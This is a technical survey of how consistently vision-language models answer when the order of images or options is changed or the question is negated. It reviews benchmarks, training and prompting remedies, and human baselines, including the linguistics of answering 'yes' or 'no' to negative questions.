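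Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*, found that image order had little effect on average accuracy. Their benchmark shows two photographs of one scene from different viewpoints and asks how many objects of some kind there are in total, whether the two views could show the same scene, or which of two objects is closer to a third. Swapping the photographs should not affect any of the answers. The researchers swapped them for four open VLMs on five sets of questions, and average accuracy changed by at most four points in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions were Gemma-4-31B, which changed by 6 points on one of the counting sets, and LLaVA-OneVision-2, which changed by 9 points on the question of which object is closer.

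Here too, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. LLaVA-OneVision-2's accuracy on whether two views were compatible did not change because the model answered "yes" to every question, which made this the least informative result in the comparison.

Cheng and colleagues asked three small VLMs 1,000 yes/no questions about pairs of images, then repeated the questions with the two images swapped and compared the individual answers. LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer both times for 73.5% of the questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 81.5%, and InternVL3.5-4B for 87.9%.

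The position of the relevant image matters too. In *Order Matters* (2024), models had to choose which of four photographs matched a caption, and the researchers moved the right photograph through all four positions. On questions it didn't always get right, IDEFICS-v2-8B was most accurate when the right photograph came first or last. Cheng and colleagues cite *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that rearranging worked examples that pair an image with text can also affect a model's answers.

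### Making models insensitive to order

The simplest remedy is to ask in several orders and take the majority answer. Paruchuri and colleagues found that voting over three orders raised average accuracy from 62.9% to 64.8%, while voting over six gave 64.0%, so the three extra orders didn't help. Having the model rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate on medical text from 30% to 18%, but left it at 29% on MathVision.

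Combining results from different orders can also make a model consistently wrong. Ok and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that a model gave each option in one order and in the reverse order. This removed about a third of the flips, but in some of those cases the method chose the same wrong option both times.

Cheng and colleagues instead changed the model so that the order of options should not affect its answer. A VLM gives each piece of its input a position number, and it processes each option using the options listed before it but not those after it. Moving an option therefore changes both its number and the information available to it. The researchers made both depend on the content of the options rather than their order. On 75 questions, the share for which LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer in all 24 orders rose from 49.3% to 96.0%. Changing only the position numbers lowered the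 share to 20.0%, and changing only the available information lowered it to 26.7%, so the two changes have to be made together.

Their method, which they published in November 2026, has three steps:

1. Give all the options the same starting position number, and prevent them from drawing on one another. For swaps of the image and the question, the two share a starting number but can draw on each other, because the model needs to relate them.
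2. Run the unmodified model once on each of about 1,600 training questions, in the original order, and record the probability it gives to each option.
3. Train the modified model to reproduce these probabilities, adjusting only a small set of added weights in the parts of the network that control attention.

The first step makes the model insensitive to order but tends to reduce its accuracy. The third step restores accuracy through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Distillation does not itself teach the model to ignore order, because the training never shows the same question in two orders. It uses correct answers only to select questions and to choose when to stop training.

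The first step should remove sensitivity to order completely, but computers round numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer in every order for 93.3% of the 75 questions at ordinary precision and for all of them at higher precision.

The researchers tested the full method on three small VLMs in eight settings, which covered reordering the options, images and worked examples, and swapping the image and the question. On average, the share of questions that the models answered the same way in every order rose from 73.2% to 98.2%. The share they answered correctly in every order rose from 53.3% to 65.6%, and average accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.2%. The first step produced about three quarters of the gain in questions answered correctly in every order.

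The improvement in accuracy is less general than the average suggests. These are the results for reordered options on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require everyday knowledge:

| Model | Average accuracy, before | Average accuracy, after | Same answer in all 24 orders, before | Same answer in all 24 orders, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.0% | 70.7% | 67.4% | 97.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.6% | 82.6% | 83.1% | 97.7% |
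| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.6% | 81.2% | 81.4% | 99.1% |

The answers became almost completely stable, while accuracy rose for one model and fell for the other two. Most of the gain in average accuracy came from other settings, especially a set of 153 questions in which the model compares two books. InternVL3.5-4B's accuracy on this set rose from 52.9% to 80.4%, while its average accuracy over the other seven settings did not change.

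Majority voting over all the orders is an alternative to distillation, and for LLaVA-1.5 it was slightly more accurate (56.9% against 56.4%). Distillation was more accurate for Qwen2.5-VL-3B (72.4% against 67.2%) and InternVL3.5-4B (69.7% against 65.8%). It also needs only one run per question, where voting needed between 2 and 24. But distillation requires access to the model's weights, so users of a commercial model have to vote or repeat the question instead.

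## Negating the question

Unlike rewording or reordering, negation should change the answer, and the right change depends on the kind of question.

### Four kinds of negation

| Kind | Original | Negated | How the two answers should relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question | Is the bench wooden? | Is the bench non-wooden? | One "yes" and one "no" |
| Choice between two options | What is parked in front of the garage, a motorcycle or a car? | What is not parked there, a motorcycle or a car? | Each option chosen once |
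| Open question | What is the color of the shirt? | What is not the color of the shirt? | Two different colors |
| Caption | The picture shows a dog. | The picture shows no dog. | Exactly one of them fits |

The yes/no relation is the strictest, and it applies to the CARETS negation pairs. Six older models mostly gave the same answer to both questions in those pairs. For the bench questions, the relation assumes that there is a bench. If there isn't, answering "no" to both could be defensible.

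Negating a question with more than two options makes it easier to answer correctly by guessing, so testers have to either correct for chance, as Schmalfuss and colleagues did, or cut the options to two.

Negation gives the weakest consistency test for open questions, because the two answers only have to differ. If a model calls a red shirt blue and then answers "red" when asked what color the shirt is not, it hasn't contradicted itself, although both answers are wrong. The answer "Tuesday" would also pass, so the tester has to check that the new answer is a color.

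Unlike a caption and its negation, two captions that each say something is missing can both be true of the same picture. Most photographs fit both "no dog" and "no cat", so a tester who wants a single right answer has to choose captions of which only one is true.

### Choosing the option that doesn't apply

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested negation with two-option questions. They started from VMCBench, a multiple-choice collection that draws on 20 VQA datasets, and had GPT-4o negate the questions with as few other changes as possible. "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" GPT-4o rejected 1,639 of the 9,018 questions, such as "Find the value of x", as impossible to negate, which left 7,379. The researchers then kept the correct answer and one random wrong answer from each question's four options, and swapped which of the two counted as correct.

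They read 100 of the results and found 97 correctly negated. Their examples of errors include "how many total singles does he not have?" and a question about a food web in which GPT-4o negated the "if" clause instead of the question itself.

Twenty open VLMs from seven families averaged 79.9% on the original questions and 50.2% on the negated ones, a drop of 29.7 points. An average of 50.2% looks like guessing, but a simple calculation suggests a different explanation. Suppose a model takes the "not" into account on a share *h* of the questions and ignores it on the rest. When it takes the "not" into account, it is right as often as on the originals (A). When it ignores the "not", it is right only as often as it was wrong on the originals (1 − A). Its accuracy on negated questions (N) is then

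N = h × A + (1 − h) × (1 − A), which gives h = (N + A − 1)/(2A − 1).

For the average model, *h* is about 50%. It is 21% for Molmo-1B, whose score fell from 80.7% to 32.2%, and 83% for Molmo-72B, whose score fell from 87.5% to 74.5%. Molmo-72B had the highest score on the negated questions in the full results, although the text of the paper lists Qwen2-VL-72B as the highest, with 72.7%. The formula does not work for InstructBLIP-7B, which did worse than a model that ignored every "not", perhaps because it often failed to pick either option.

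Zhang and colleagues report accuracy but not consistency. With two answer options, though, accuracy on the original and negated questions sets limits on consistency. The average model got exactly one answer right in at least 29.7% of pairs, so its self-consistency was at most 70.3%. For Qwen2-VL-72B, which scored 92.2% on the original questions, self-consistency must be between 64.9% and 80.5%.

### Larger models and negation

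Zhang and colleagues describe a U-shaped trend, in which accuracy on negated questions falls as models grow and then recovers. They suggest that small models ignore the "not", that somewhat larger models also ignore it but answer the original question better and so get the negated one wrong more often, and that only the largest models take the "not" into account. The formula above supports this reasoning, because raising A lowers N when *h* is below one half.

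Their results don't fit this account well.

| Family (sizes in billions of parameters) | Accuracy on negated questions, smallest model to largest |
|---|---|
| Cambrian (8, 13, 34) | 55.7%, 50.3%, 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL (1.3, 7) | 37.2%, 41.9% |
| InstructBLIP (7, 13) | 28.9%, 35.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7, 13) | 47.9%, 40.3% |
| Molmo (1, two versions of 7, 72) | 32.2%, 38.6% and 55.3%, 74.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (2, 7, 72) | 53.4%, 57.2%, 72.7% |
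| VILA1.5 (3, 8, 13, 40) | 44.8%, 56.2%, 51.2%, 70.5% |

Four of the seven model families improve with each increase in size, and only Cambrian gets worse and then better. The three declines, in Cambrian, LLaVA and VILA, all come at the 13-billion model. At each of those steps, accuracy on the original questions changed by about one point or less, while accuracy on the negated questions fell by 5 to 8 points, so better answers to the original questions can't explain the declines. The 13-billion models must have ignored the "not" more often, perhaps because of the language models they were built on. The safer conclusion is that the very large models did best and that size predicts little among the small ones.

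### Captions that mention an absence

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud et al., 2025) introduced NegBench, a benchmark that uses captions. In one task, a model picks the caption that fits a photograph when some captions mention things that are absent. The paper dealt mainly with CLIP and related models, which perform near chance on negated captions.

Newer VLMs are far better at picking the right caption, but not at judging each caption separately. In *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026) gave 11 open VLMs NegBench's multiple-choice questions on photographs from COCO and VOC2007. They then asked a separate yes/no question about each caption, and combined the model's confidence that the right caption fits with its confidence that the others don't.

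| Model | COCO, picking a caption | COCO, separate yes/no questions | VOC2007, picking a caption | VOC2007, separate yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.0-8B | 93.2% | 54.1% | 95.4% | 70.3% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 91.2% | 48.3% | 92.0% | 74.2% |
| InternVL-2.0-8B | 48.8% | 45.6% | 58.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 72.0% | 42.1% | 87.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.7% | 20.9% | 85.4% | 54.8% |
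| Qwen-VL-7B-Chat | 24.3% | 36.9% | 23.7% | 61.6% |

The 11 models averaged 67.6% accuracy on COCO when picking a caption and 43.9% on the separate questions. From version 2.0 to 2.5, InternVL's accuracy at picking captions nearly doubled, while its accuracy on the separate questions rose by less than three points. A model can pick the best of several captions by comparing them, without determining whether any of them is true.

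Qwen-VL-7B-Chat had the reverse gap, picking captions at about the rate of chance but scoring 61.6% on the separate questions on VOC2007. It may have had trouble with the multiple-choice format, as LLaVA-1.5 did when it had to answer with a letter. The gaps show that the format matters, but Gu and colleagues have no matching set of captions without negation, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from negation. All 11 models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, too narrow a range to show an effect of size.

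### Asking the same thing both ways

Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested yes/no negation more directly in *NEGT2IBENCH*, though they mainly studied whether image generators follow negated requests, such as making a bench out of something else when asked for "a non-wooden bench". Because VLMs are often used to judge such images, they checked eight VLM judges against human labels on 600 generated images. For each negated requirement, they asked the judge both the positive and the negated question, such as "is the bench wooden?" and "is the bench non-wooden?"

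They report how often the judge's answer reversed between the two wordings, which is self-consistency on a directional test and should be 100%. They also report a complementarity error, the average of

|p₁ + p₂ − 1|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "yes" to the positive and the negated question. A judge that gives "wooden" a probability of 0.9 should give "non-wooden" 0.1, for an error of 0. If it gives 0.9 and 0.8, the error is 0.7.

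| Judge | Answer reversed | Complementarity error | Accuracy, positive wording | Accuracy, negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAScore | 80.0% | 0.160 | 61.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.5% | 0.225 | 80.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.1% | 0.364 | 77.1% | 64.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.9% | 0.361 | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.1% | 0.381 | 76.7% | 59.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 46.7% | 0.431 | 73.0% | 54.7% |
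| mPLUG | 46.3% | 0.330 | 59.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.7% | 0.589 | 72.4% | 59.7% |

The accuracies cover the same 520 or so requirements, so the identity for yes/no pairs gives the share each judge got right in both wordings. That share is about 65% for Qwen3-VL-32B, 50% for VQAScore and 36% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. VQAScore reversed its answers most often, but it was wrong in both wordings in roughly 30% of cases.

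A judge that gives both a question and its negation a probability near 0.5 has a complementarity error near zero, even if it answers both the same way. This may be why mPLUG has a lower error than Qwen3-VL-8B despite reversing its answer less often.

Judges also fail in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" to most negated questions. It was right 95.6% of the time when the negated statement was false, but only 26.4% of the time when it was true (the bench really was non-wooden). Qwen3-VL-8B mostly answered "yes", and was right on 91.4% of the true statements and 36.4% of the false ones. Larger models weren't reliably better here either, since the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 reversed its answers less often than the 8-billion-parameter version.

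### Open questions

For open questions, Yoon and colleagues measure how often negation changes a model's correct answer and how often the changed answer is still of the right kind, for example a color when the question is about color. Their image questions come from GQA and from PTR, a benchmark of questions about the parts of objects, such as "what is the color of the sleep area of the bed?"

| Model | GQA, answer changed | GQA, changed answer of the right kind | PTR, answer changed | PTR, changed answer of the right kind | Text questions, answer changed |
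|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 46.3% | 93.0% | 31.8% | 97.3% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 58.3% | 94.9% | 44.4% | 99.1% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 77.5% | 94.1% | 72.5% | 98.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.2% | 96.1% | 66.2% | 98.9% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 61.4% | 97.5% | 57.1% | 98.4% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.7% | 97.9% | 68.6% | 99.4% | 54.8% |

The last column is the average over four sets of text-only questions. Within the Gemma 3 family, the only one here with several sizes, larger models did better on both image sets.

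When a model changes its answer, it nearly always gives one of the right kind, so the usual failure is repeating the original answer. The figures for whether the new answer is of the right kind are less certain than the others. GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the answers, including its own, and the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three people. It matched the human majority in 98.0% of cases on whether the answer had changed, but in only 84.6% of 39 cases on whether the new answer was of the right kind.

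### Language or vision?

A VLM can fail a negated question because it misreads the picture or because it mishandles the "not". The NEGT2IBENCH probe separates the two fairly well, since it holds the picture and the fact constant and changes only the wording. InternVL3.5-38B was wrong on 23.3% of the requirements when the question was positive and on 40.1% when it was negated, so negation added almost 17 percentage points of error. Qwen3-VL-32B's error rose from 19.6% to 27.9%. For both models, the errors under positive wording are more numerous than the ones negation added. They are not all failures of vision, because individual annotators agreed with their colleagues' verdict on only 80.0% of these requirements, so some of the pictures were unclear.

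In NegVQA, results on questions that require reading text in the picture, such as the author's name on a book cover, also suggest that the difficulty lies in language. Molmo-1B answered 92.0% of these correctly in their original form, so it could evidently read the text, but only 30.4% when they were negated, for example by asking who was not the author. Molmo-72B dropped only from 96.7% to 93.9%, but it fell further on questions that required reasoning, from 78.2% to 64.7%. Its ability to handle negation therefore varies with the type of question.

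Models also have trouble with negation when there is no picture. Yoon and colleagues found that every model except Gemma 3-4B correctly changed its answer more often on image questions than on text questions, and Gemma 3-4B did equally well on both. The comparison is rough because the text questions covered different subjects, such as capitals and family relations in invented worlds, but it gives no sign that pictures make negation harder.

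Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, studied text-only negation in more detail with a benchmark called CRTBench. It has 350 families of five questions, each made up of a base question and four logical rewrites. If the base question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that rain makes the ground wet, the rewrites are:

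- **Contrapositive:** the rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", and the answer stays "yes".
- **Double negation:** "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?", where the answer also stays "yes".
- **Negation flip:** "Is the ground not wet?", where the answer becomes "no".
- **Passive:** "Is the ground made wet?", where the answer stays "yes".

GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it got all five questions right in only 60.3% of the families. Gu and Chen call the second figure family consistency, although it is comprehensive accuracy over five questions.

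The contrapositive caused the most failures and single negation the fewest. GPT-5.4-mini got both the base question and its contrapositive right in 72.4% of families, compared with 84.6% for double negation and 94.6% for single negation. These rates imply about 163 failures on individual rewrites across 139 families, so most of the failing families contained only one bad rewrite. The 60.3% therefore makes the model look worse than its error rate on any one question does.

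The reasoning model o4-mini got 96.9% of the families entirely right. High-effort reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 86.6% with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised its score on nested negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered its score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, because the model wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of those 250 questions.

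Current text models can usually handle one plain "not" in a yes/no question, while VLMs of around 8 billion parameters often can't. But this comparison mixes models of different sizes and generations. A cleaner experiment would give one VLM the same negated questions, first with the picture and then with a written description instead, as Khemlani and colleagues did for left and right.

### Why models repeat the original answer

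Yoon and colleagues found that the word "not" shifts Gemma 3-12B's internal state, at the point where the model forms its answer, in much the same direction for every question. When they subtracted this shift, the model went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

The shift weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer, strengthens the parts that represent its category (a city, say), and activates neurons that favor particular members of that category. When asked what is not the capital of Spain, the model suppresses "Madrid" and promotes a favorite such as "Paris". The favorite tends to stay the same whatever the original answer was, so the method can backfire on a question about France by promoting the original answer. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers compared, models repeated the original answer more often when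 it was also their favorite.

The same mechanism was active but weaker when the model failed. Under negation, one attention head, a component that controls which words the model draws on, gave less of its attention to words that point to the original answer (such as "Spain"). This share fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the original answer. Doubling the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons stopped the model from repeating its answer in about 41% of the failed cases.

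Models also repeated their answers more often when they had been more confident in them. Yoon and colleagues infer that the suppression is too weak to overcome an answer given with high confidence. The evidence for this is incomplete, because retrieval of the original answer was no stronger in failed cases in any of the four models they checked. They also tested the failures only on text questions, and subtracting the shift had much less effect on Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1-8B than on the Gemma models.

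### Training a stronger correction

Their remedy is a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It starts from the scores that the untrained model gives to each possible first word of its answer, and exaggerates the change that negation already causes:

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores).

When β is 1, the target is the model's current output on the negated question. The method uses the smallest β that puts another word ahead of the original answer by at least the lead the original answer had over its nearest rival. Suppose "blue" leads "red" by 3 points on the original question and by 2 on the negated one. Negation moved the gap by 1 point, but the target has to move it by 6 to put "red" ahead by 3, so β is 6. The correction is larger when the model was more confident in its original answer. The training also penalizes any change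 in the model's answers to ordinary questions.

The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on about 15,000 pairs of text questions. On new questions of the same kind, the answer-change rate rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On the other five benchmarks, which include GQA and PTR, it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original questions stayed at about 37%. They don't give separate results for the image questions, so it is uncertain how much of this gain carries over to pictures.

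Simpler training methods changed as many answers, but the new answers were worse. With two methods that mainly pushed the model away from its original answer, only 53% to 58% of the changed answers on those five benchmarks were of the right kind. Training on sample alternatives kept the answers of the right kind, but the model came to rely on a few stock replies. When the stock reply it used most was also the original answer, it changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, down from 34.2% before training. For ALiT, the paper reports 40.2% in those cases and 67.1% in the others. Any average of these two figures is below 85.0%, so they must describe a different set of questions or contain an error.

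### Prompting for negation

A user who can't retrain a model can change the prompt. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, proposed a method that works as follows:

1. GPT-4o turns a few hundred ordinary VQA questions into negated ones, each with two options and a known answer.
2. A program reduces each new question to a skeleton by replacing its specific words with placeholders, so that "Which animal is not standing?" becomes "Which X is not Y?"
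3. The VLM sees three of the prepared questions with a similar structure and writes a one-sentence strategy for answering them.
4. The program puts the skeleton and the strategy in front of the new question, and saves them for later questions with the same skeleton.

Saving the strategies cut the time GPT-4o spent on writing them for 1,000 questions from 2,238 seconds to 51.

| Model | NegVQA, plain prompt | NegVQA, with skeleton and strategy |
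|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 51.0% | 54.4% |

Unaided models have improved somewhat on NegVQA since the first results. Qwen3-VL-8B came within about two points of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, although the 2-billion-parameter version was no better than its predecessor.

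The method also helped on 1,000 questions, generated by a language model, that express exclusion or absence without using the words "not", "no" or "without". GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.6% to 64.2%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 50.5% to 67.6%.

Much of the gain on NegVQA may come from simply reminding the models what a negative question asks for. The three 8-billion-parameter models averaged 69.6% with a plain prompt, 74.2% with a randomly chosen skeleton and strategy, and 77.0% with the matched skeleton and strategy. According to one of the generated strategies, the right answer to a negative question is the option with "the incorrect attribute or action". This nearly gives away the scoring rule on NegVQA, where the right answer is always the option that was wrong before the question was negated. It doesn't help with open questions. Cai and colleagues report only accuracy on negated questions,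 so their results don't show whether the models' answers to a question and its negation became more consistent.

A hand-written rule worked much less reliably. It told the model to remove the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option. A model that followed the rule exactly would do as well on negated questions as on ordinary ones. The rule helped both InternVL3 models on NegVQA, but Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 51.0% to 29.8%, which would fit with the model often answering the positive question and then failing to switch.

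All eight judges in the NEGT2IBENCH probe were more accurate on positive questions than on negated ones, by 2.5 to 18.3 points. A tester can therefore ask whether the bench is wooden, rather than whether it is not wooden, and reverse the yes/no answer in software, provided there is a bench in the picture.

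## How people answer the same questions

People also contradict themselves, so a model's consistency score is easier to judge alongside a human score on the same questions. Few studies have collected human scores, and the study by Jimenez and colleagues appears to be the only one in VQA that scored people on rewording, reordering and negation together.

### The human scores in CARETS

Jimenez and colleagues sampled 100 pairs for each question type in each test. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered every question. Each worker needed a 97% approval rating and at least 500 completed tasks. A task had 24 questions, including four with known answers that workers had to get right before they could submit. Workers earned 50 cents per task and took about two minutes, or five seconds per question.

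Workers could also choose "ambiguous" instead of an ordinary answer. The human answer was the one most of the five workers gave. A question counted as wrong if no answer had a majority or if the majority chose "ambiguous".

| Change | Human self-consistency | Best model's self-consistency | Human accuracy | Best model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 96.6% | 86.4% | 86.2% | 67.8% |
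| Reordering | 98.8% | 71.0% | 79.1% | 63.3% |
| Negation | 88.5% | 28.1% | 78.3% | 52.3% |

People were more consistent than the best of the six older models on every test, by 10 points for rewording, 28 for reordering and 60 for negation. The human samples were small, and the one for negation had at most 300 pairs, so people's 88.5% consistency score on that test could be off by about four points either way.

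Human accuracy seems low for questions as simple as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. When the questions were reordered, people gave matching answers to 98.8% of the pairs, but gave the recorded answer to both questions in only 78.8%. In the other 20%, their two answers matched each other but not the recorded answer. If the errors on the two questions had been independent, people would have given the recorded answer to both in only about 63% of the pairs. The errors must therefore come from something the questions share, such as the photograph or its GQA annotations. Bitton and colleagues' crowd workers also often disagreed with the GQA annotations. Some of the 20% may also be pairs that most workers called ambiguous both times.

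Models can therefore exceed human accuracy. After training on 95,000 extra template questions, LXMERT scored 82.1% on reordering and 88.3% on negation, both above the human figures. As on GQA, it had probably learned how the annotators tend to label things rather than learned to see better than people.

People were about equally accurate on questions with two options (83.4%) and three options (83.9%). Before the extra training, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 62.4% with two options to 55.4% with three.

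### What a vote of five can hide

The human self-consistency of 96.6% describes the combined answers of five people. Voting removes most individual slips, so the figure does not measure how consistent a typical worker was.

Suppose each worker answers a yes/no question correctly with probability 0.85, independently of the other workers and of their own other answers. One worker's two answers fit together when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. The vote is right when at least three of the five workers are right:

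10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 0.85⁵ = 97.3%.

The vote's two answers are therefore consistent 0.973² + 0.027² = 94.8% of the time, compared with about 75% for the same people answering individually.

This example doesn't describe the CARETS workers exactly, because their vote would then have been 97% accurate instead of 78% to 86%. Many workers must have disagreed with the recorded answer in the same way, and voting can't remove an error that most voters make. Consistency depends on how often a worker gives the group's usual answer, whether or not it is correct. If we treat every question as yes/no, we can calculate this rate from the vote's consistency, then use it to calculate the consistency of one person.

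| Change | Consistency of the vote | Chance that a worker gives the usual answer | Consistency of one worker | Consistency of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 96.6% | 87% | 78% | 86.4% |
| Reordering | 98.8% | 91% | 84% | 71.0% |
| Negation | 88.5% | 80% | 68% | 28.1% |

The figures for one worker are lower limits, because the calculation spreads disagreement evenly over all questions. If workers disagreed on only a few unclear questions and were unanimous on the rest, one worker would be nearly as consistent as the vote. The calculation is also rough for rewording and reordering, where many questions list two or three options.

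A single person is clearly more consistent than the best model on negation, and probably on reordering too. On rewording, the best model's 86.4% is within the range for one person, 78% to 97%, so the CARETS results don't show that one person handles rewording more consistently than a good model from before 2022. A fairer comparison would use the answers of single workers, or give the models a vote of five as well.

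Jimenez and colleagues do not say whether the same worker answered both questions of a pair. If different workers did, the score measures agreement between two groups of people rather than self-consistency. If the same worker saw both questions within two minutes, they may have remembered their first answer and repeated it. The models answered each question separately, so they had no memory of an earlier answer.

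### Why people do worse on negated questions

The workers' vote was right on 82.5% of the original questions in the negation test but only 74.0% of the negated ones. (One of the published figures must be slightly off, since the share of pairs with both answers right is 74.5%, and it can't be higher than the share of negated questions answered correctly.)

In English, "yes" and "no" are ambiguous answers to a negative question. *Going beyond semantics* (Noveck, Petit and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Do you not eat meat?". Either answer could mean that the person eats meat or that they don't.

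Other languages have clearer rules. Gonzalez, Henninger and Davidson (2019), in *Answering negative questions in American Sign Language*, distinguish two systems. In a truth-based system such as Korean, "yes" confirms the negative statement and "no" rejects it. In a polarity-based system such as Swedish, a negative answer goes with a negative fact, so someone who isn't tired answers "no" to "Are you not tired?". Swedish has a special word, "jo", for a person who is tired after all. Applied to the CARETS question "Are there no apples in this picture?", the two systems give opposite answers:

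| What the picture shows | Truth-based answer | Polarity-based answer | Recorded answer in CARETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No apples | Yes | No | Yes |
| Apples | No | Yes | No |

CARETS assumes the truth-based system, but English speakers use both. According to Brasoveanu, Farkas and Roelofsen (2013), a person who agrees with "Paul stepped forward" can only say "yes", while a person who agrees with "Paul did not step forward" can say either "yes" or "no". Zhang (2019), in *From No, she does to Yes, she does*, describes the typical English answers to "Doesn't she like cats?" as "Yes, she does" and "No, she doesn't". In Mandarin they are "No, she does" and "Yes, she doesn't", which is the system CARETS expects its English-speaking workers to use. Questions that start with "doesn't" may work a little differently from "Are there no apples?", but a worker who applies the usual English habit to "Are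 there no apples?" will get it wrong despite understanding the question.

This ambiguity also affects how we should read the models' scores. A person who always follows the polarity-based system answers "yes" to both "Are there any apples?" and "Are there no apples?" when there are apples, and "no" to both when there are none. A model that ignores the word "no" gives the same answers, so we can't tell from low self-consistency on these pairs whether a model overlooked the negation or followed a common English convention.

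The formula that put the average VLM on NegVQA at 50% estimates how often an answerer handles negation as the recorded answers require. It gives about 87% for the CARETS workers and about 9% for LXMERT. Even if convention explained some of the models' failures, it can't explain why they fell so far below English-speaking workers who faced the same ambiguity. Tests without yes/no answers are better evidence that models mishandle negation, because questions such as which of two vehicles is not parked outside, or what color a shirt is not, avoid confusion over the meaning of "yes".

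People also find negative statements harder to check, even when the meaning of the answer is clear. The classic evidence comes from Clark and Chase's 1972 experiments, in which people saw a simple picture, such as a star above a cross, and decided whether a sentence described it. Psychology Software Tools offers a version with 128 trials. Participants see an asterisk and a plus sign, one above the other, then read a sentence about them and press one key for true and another for false.

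*The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* (2021) describes the model that Clark and Chase proposed. People turn both the sentence and the picture into an abstract form, such as above(star, cross), and compare the two step by step. The person begins by assuming that the sentence is true and reverses this judgment at each mismatch. Take a picture of a star above a cross:

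- "The star is above the cross" matches the picture at every step, so there are no reversals.
- "The cross is above the star" has one mismatch, in the order of the shapes, so the judgment becomes "false".
- "The star is not above the cross" has the shapes in the right order, but the "not" has no counterpart in the picture, so one reversal gives "false".
- "The cross is not above the star" has both mismatches. The judgment goes from "true" to "false" and back to "true".

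Each reversal takes time, as does reading the "not", so the model predicts that true negative sentences take longest. In *Verifying Negative Sentences* (2021), Wang, Sun and colleagues report that this is the usual finding, and that people are faster to judge a positive sentence true than false, but slower to judge a negative sentence true than false. They attribute the pattern to context, arguing that a negative sentence strongly suggests that someone expected the positive one to be true. For example, "There are no apples" is a natural remark when somebody thought there would be some.

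*The Post-verbal Effect of Negators in Mongolian Contradictory Negations* (2021) reports that negative sentences lead to slower answers and more errors. Slower answers alone wouldn't lower an accuracy score, but workers who spend five seconds on a question may also make some of these errors.

Difficulty and ambiguity both predict that people do worst when the picture has no apples and the recorded answer is "yes". The negative sentence is true in that case, and English speakers freely use either "yes" or "no" to agree with it. Jimenez and colleagues do not report human scores separately for the two kinds of picture, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

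Their antonym test shows that the problem comes from the negation, not from having to reverse an answer. When "Do you think that the wood table is short?" becomes "Do you think that the wood table is long?", the answer should also reverse, but the workers were slightly more accurate on the changed questions (89%) than on the originals (86%). Their self-consistency on antonyms was 89.0%, no better than on negation, perhaps because a table of middling length is neither short nor long.

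When Elfatairy and colleagues had annotators judge generated images for NEGT2IBENCH, the annotators also agreed less often about negated statements. A tester could offer "there are apples" and "there are no apples" as the answers instead of "yes" and "no", which would remove the ambiguity of negated questions but not their extra difficulty.

### Human consistency in GQA and MM-R3

The GQA human consistency score, 98.4%, also comes from a vote. Hudson and Manning collected five answers to each of 4,000 random questions on Mechanical Turk and took the majority. These answers were 89.3% accurate overall, but 98.4% accurate on questions that followed from one already answered correctly. Disagreements with the recorded answers apparently cluster on particular objects, as they did on particular pairs in CARETS, so a person who agrees with the annotator that an apple is red will rarely disagree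 about whether it is green.

The 98.4% is therefore not comparable with the 96.6% for rewording in CARETS, which includes pairs answered wrongly. People got 94.3% of GQA's questions with two alternatives right, but only 83.4% of the two-option questions in CARETS, although both studies used scene graphs and a majority of five workers. The difference must come from how the questions were worded, which wrong options were chosen or how careful the workers were, but the scores don't show which.

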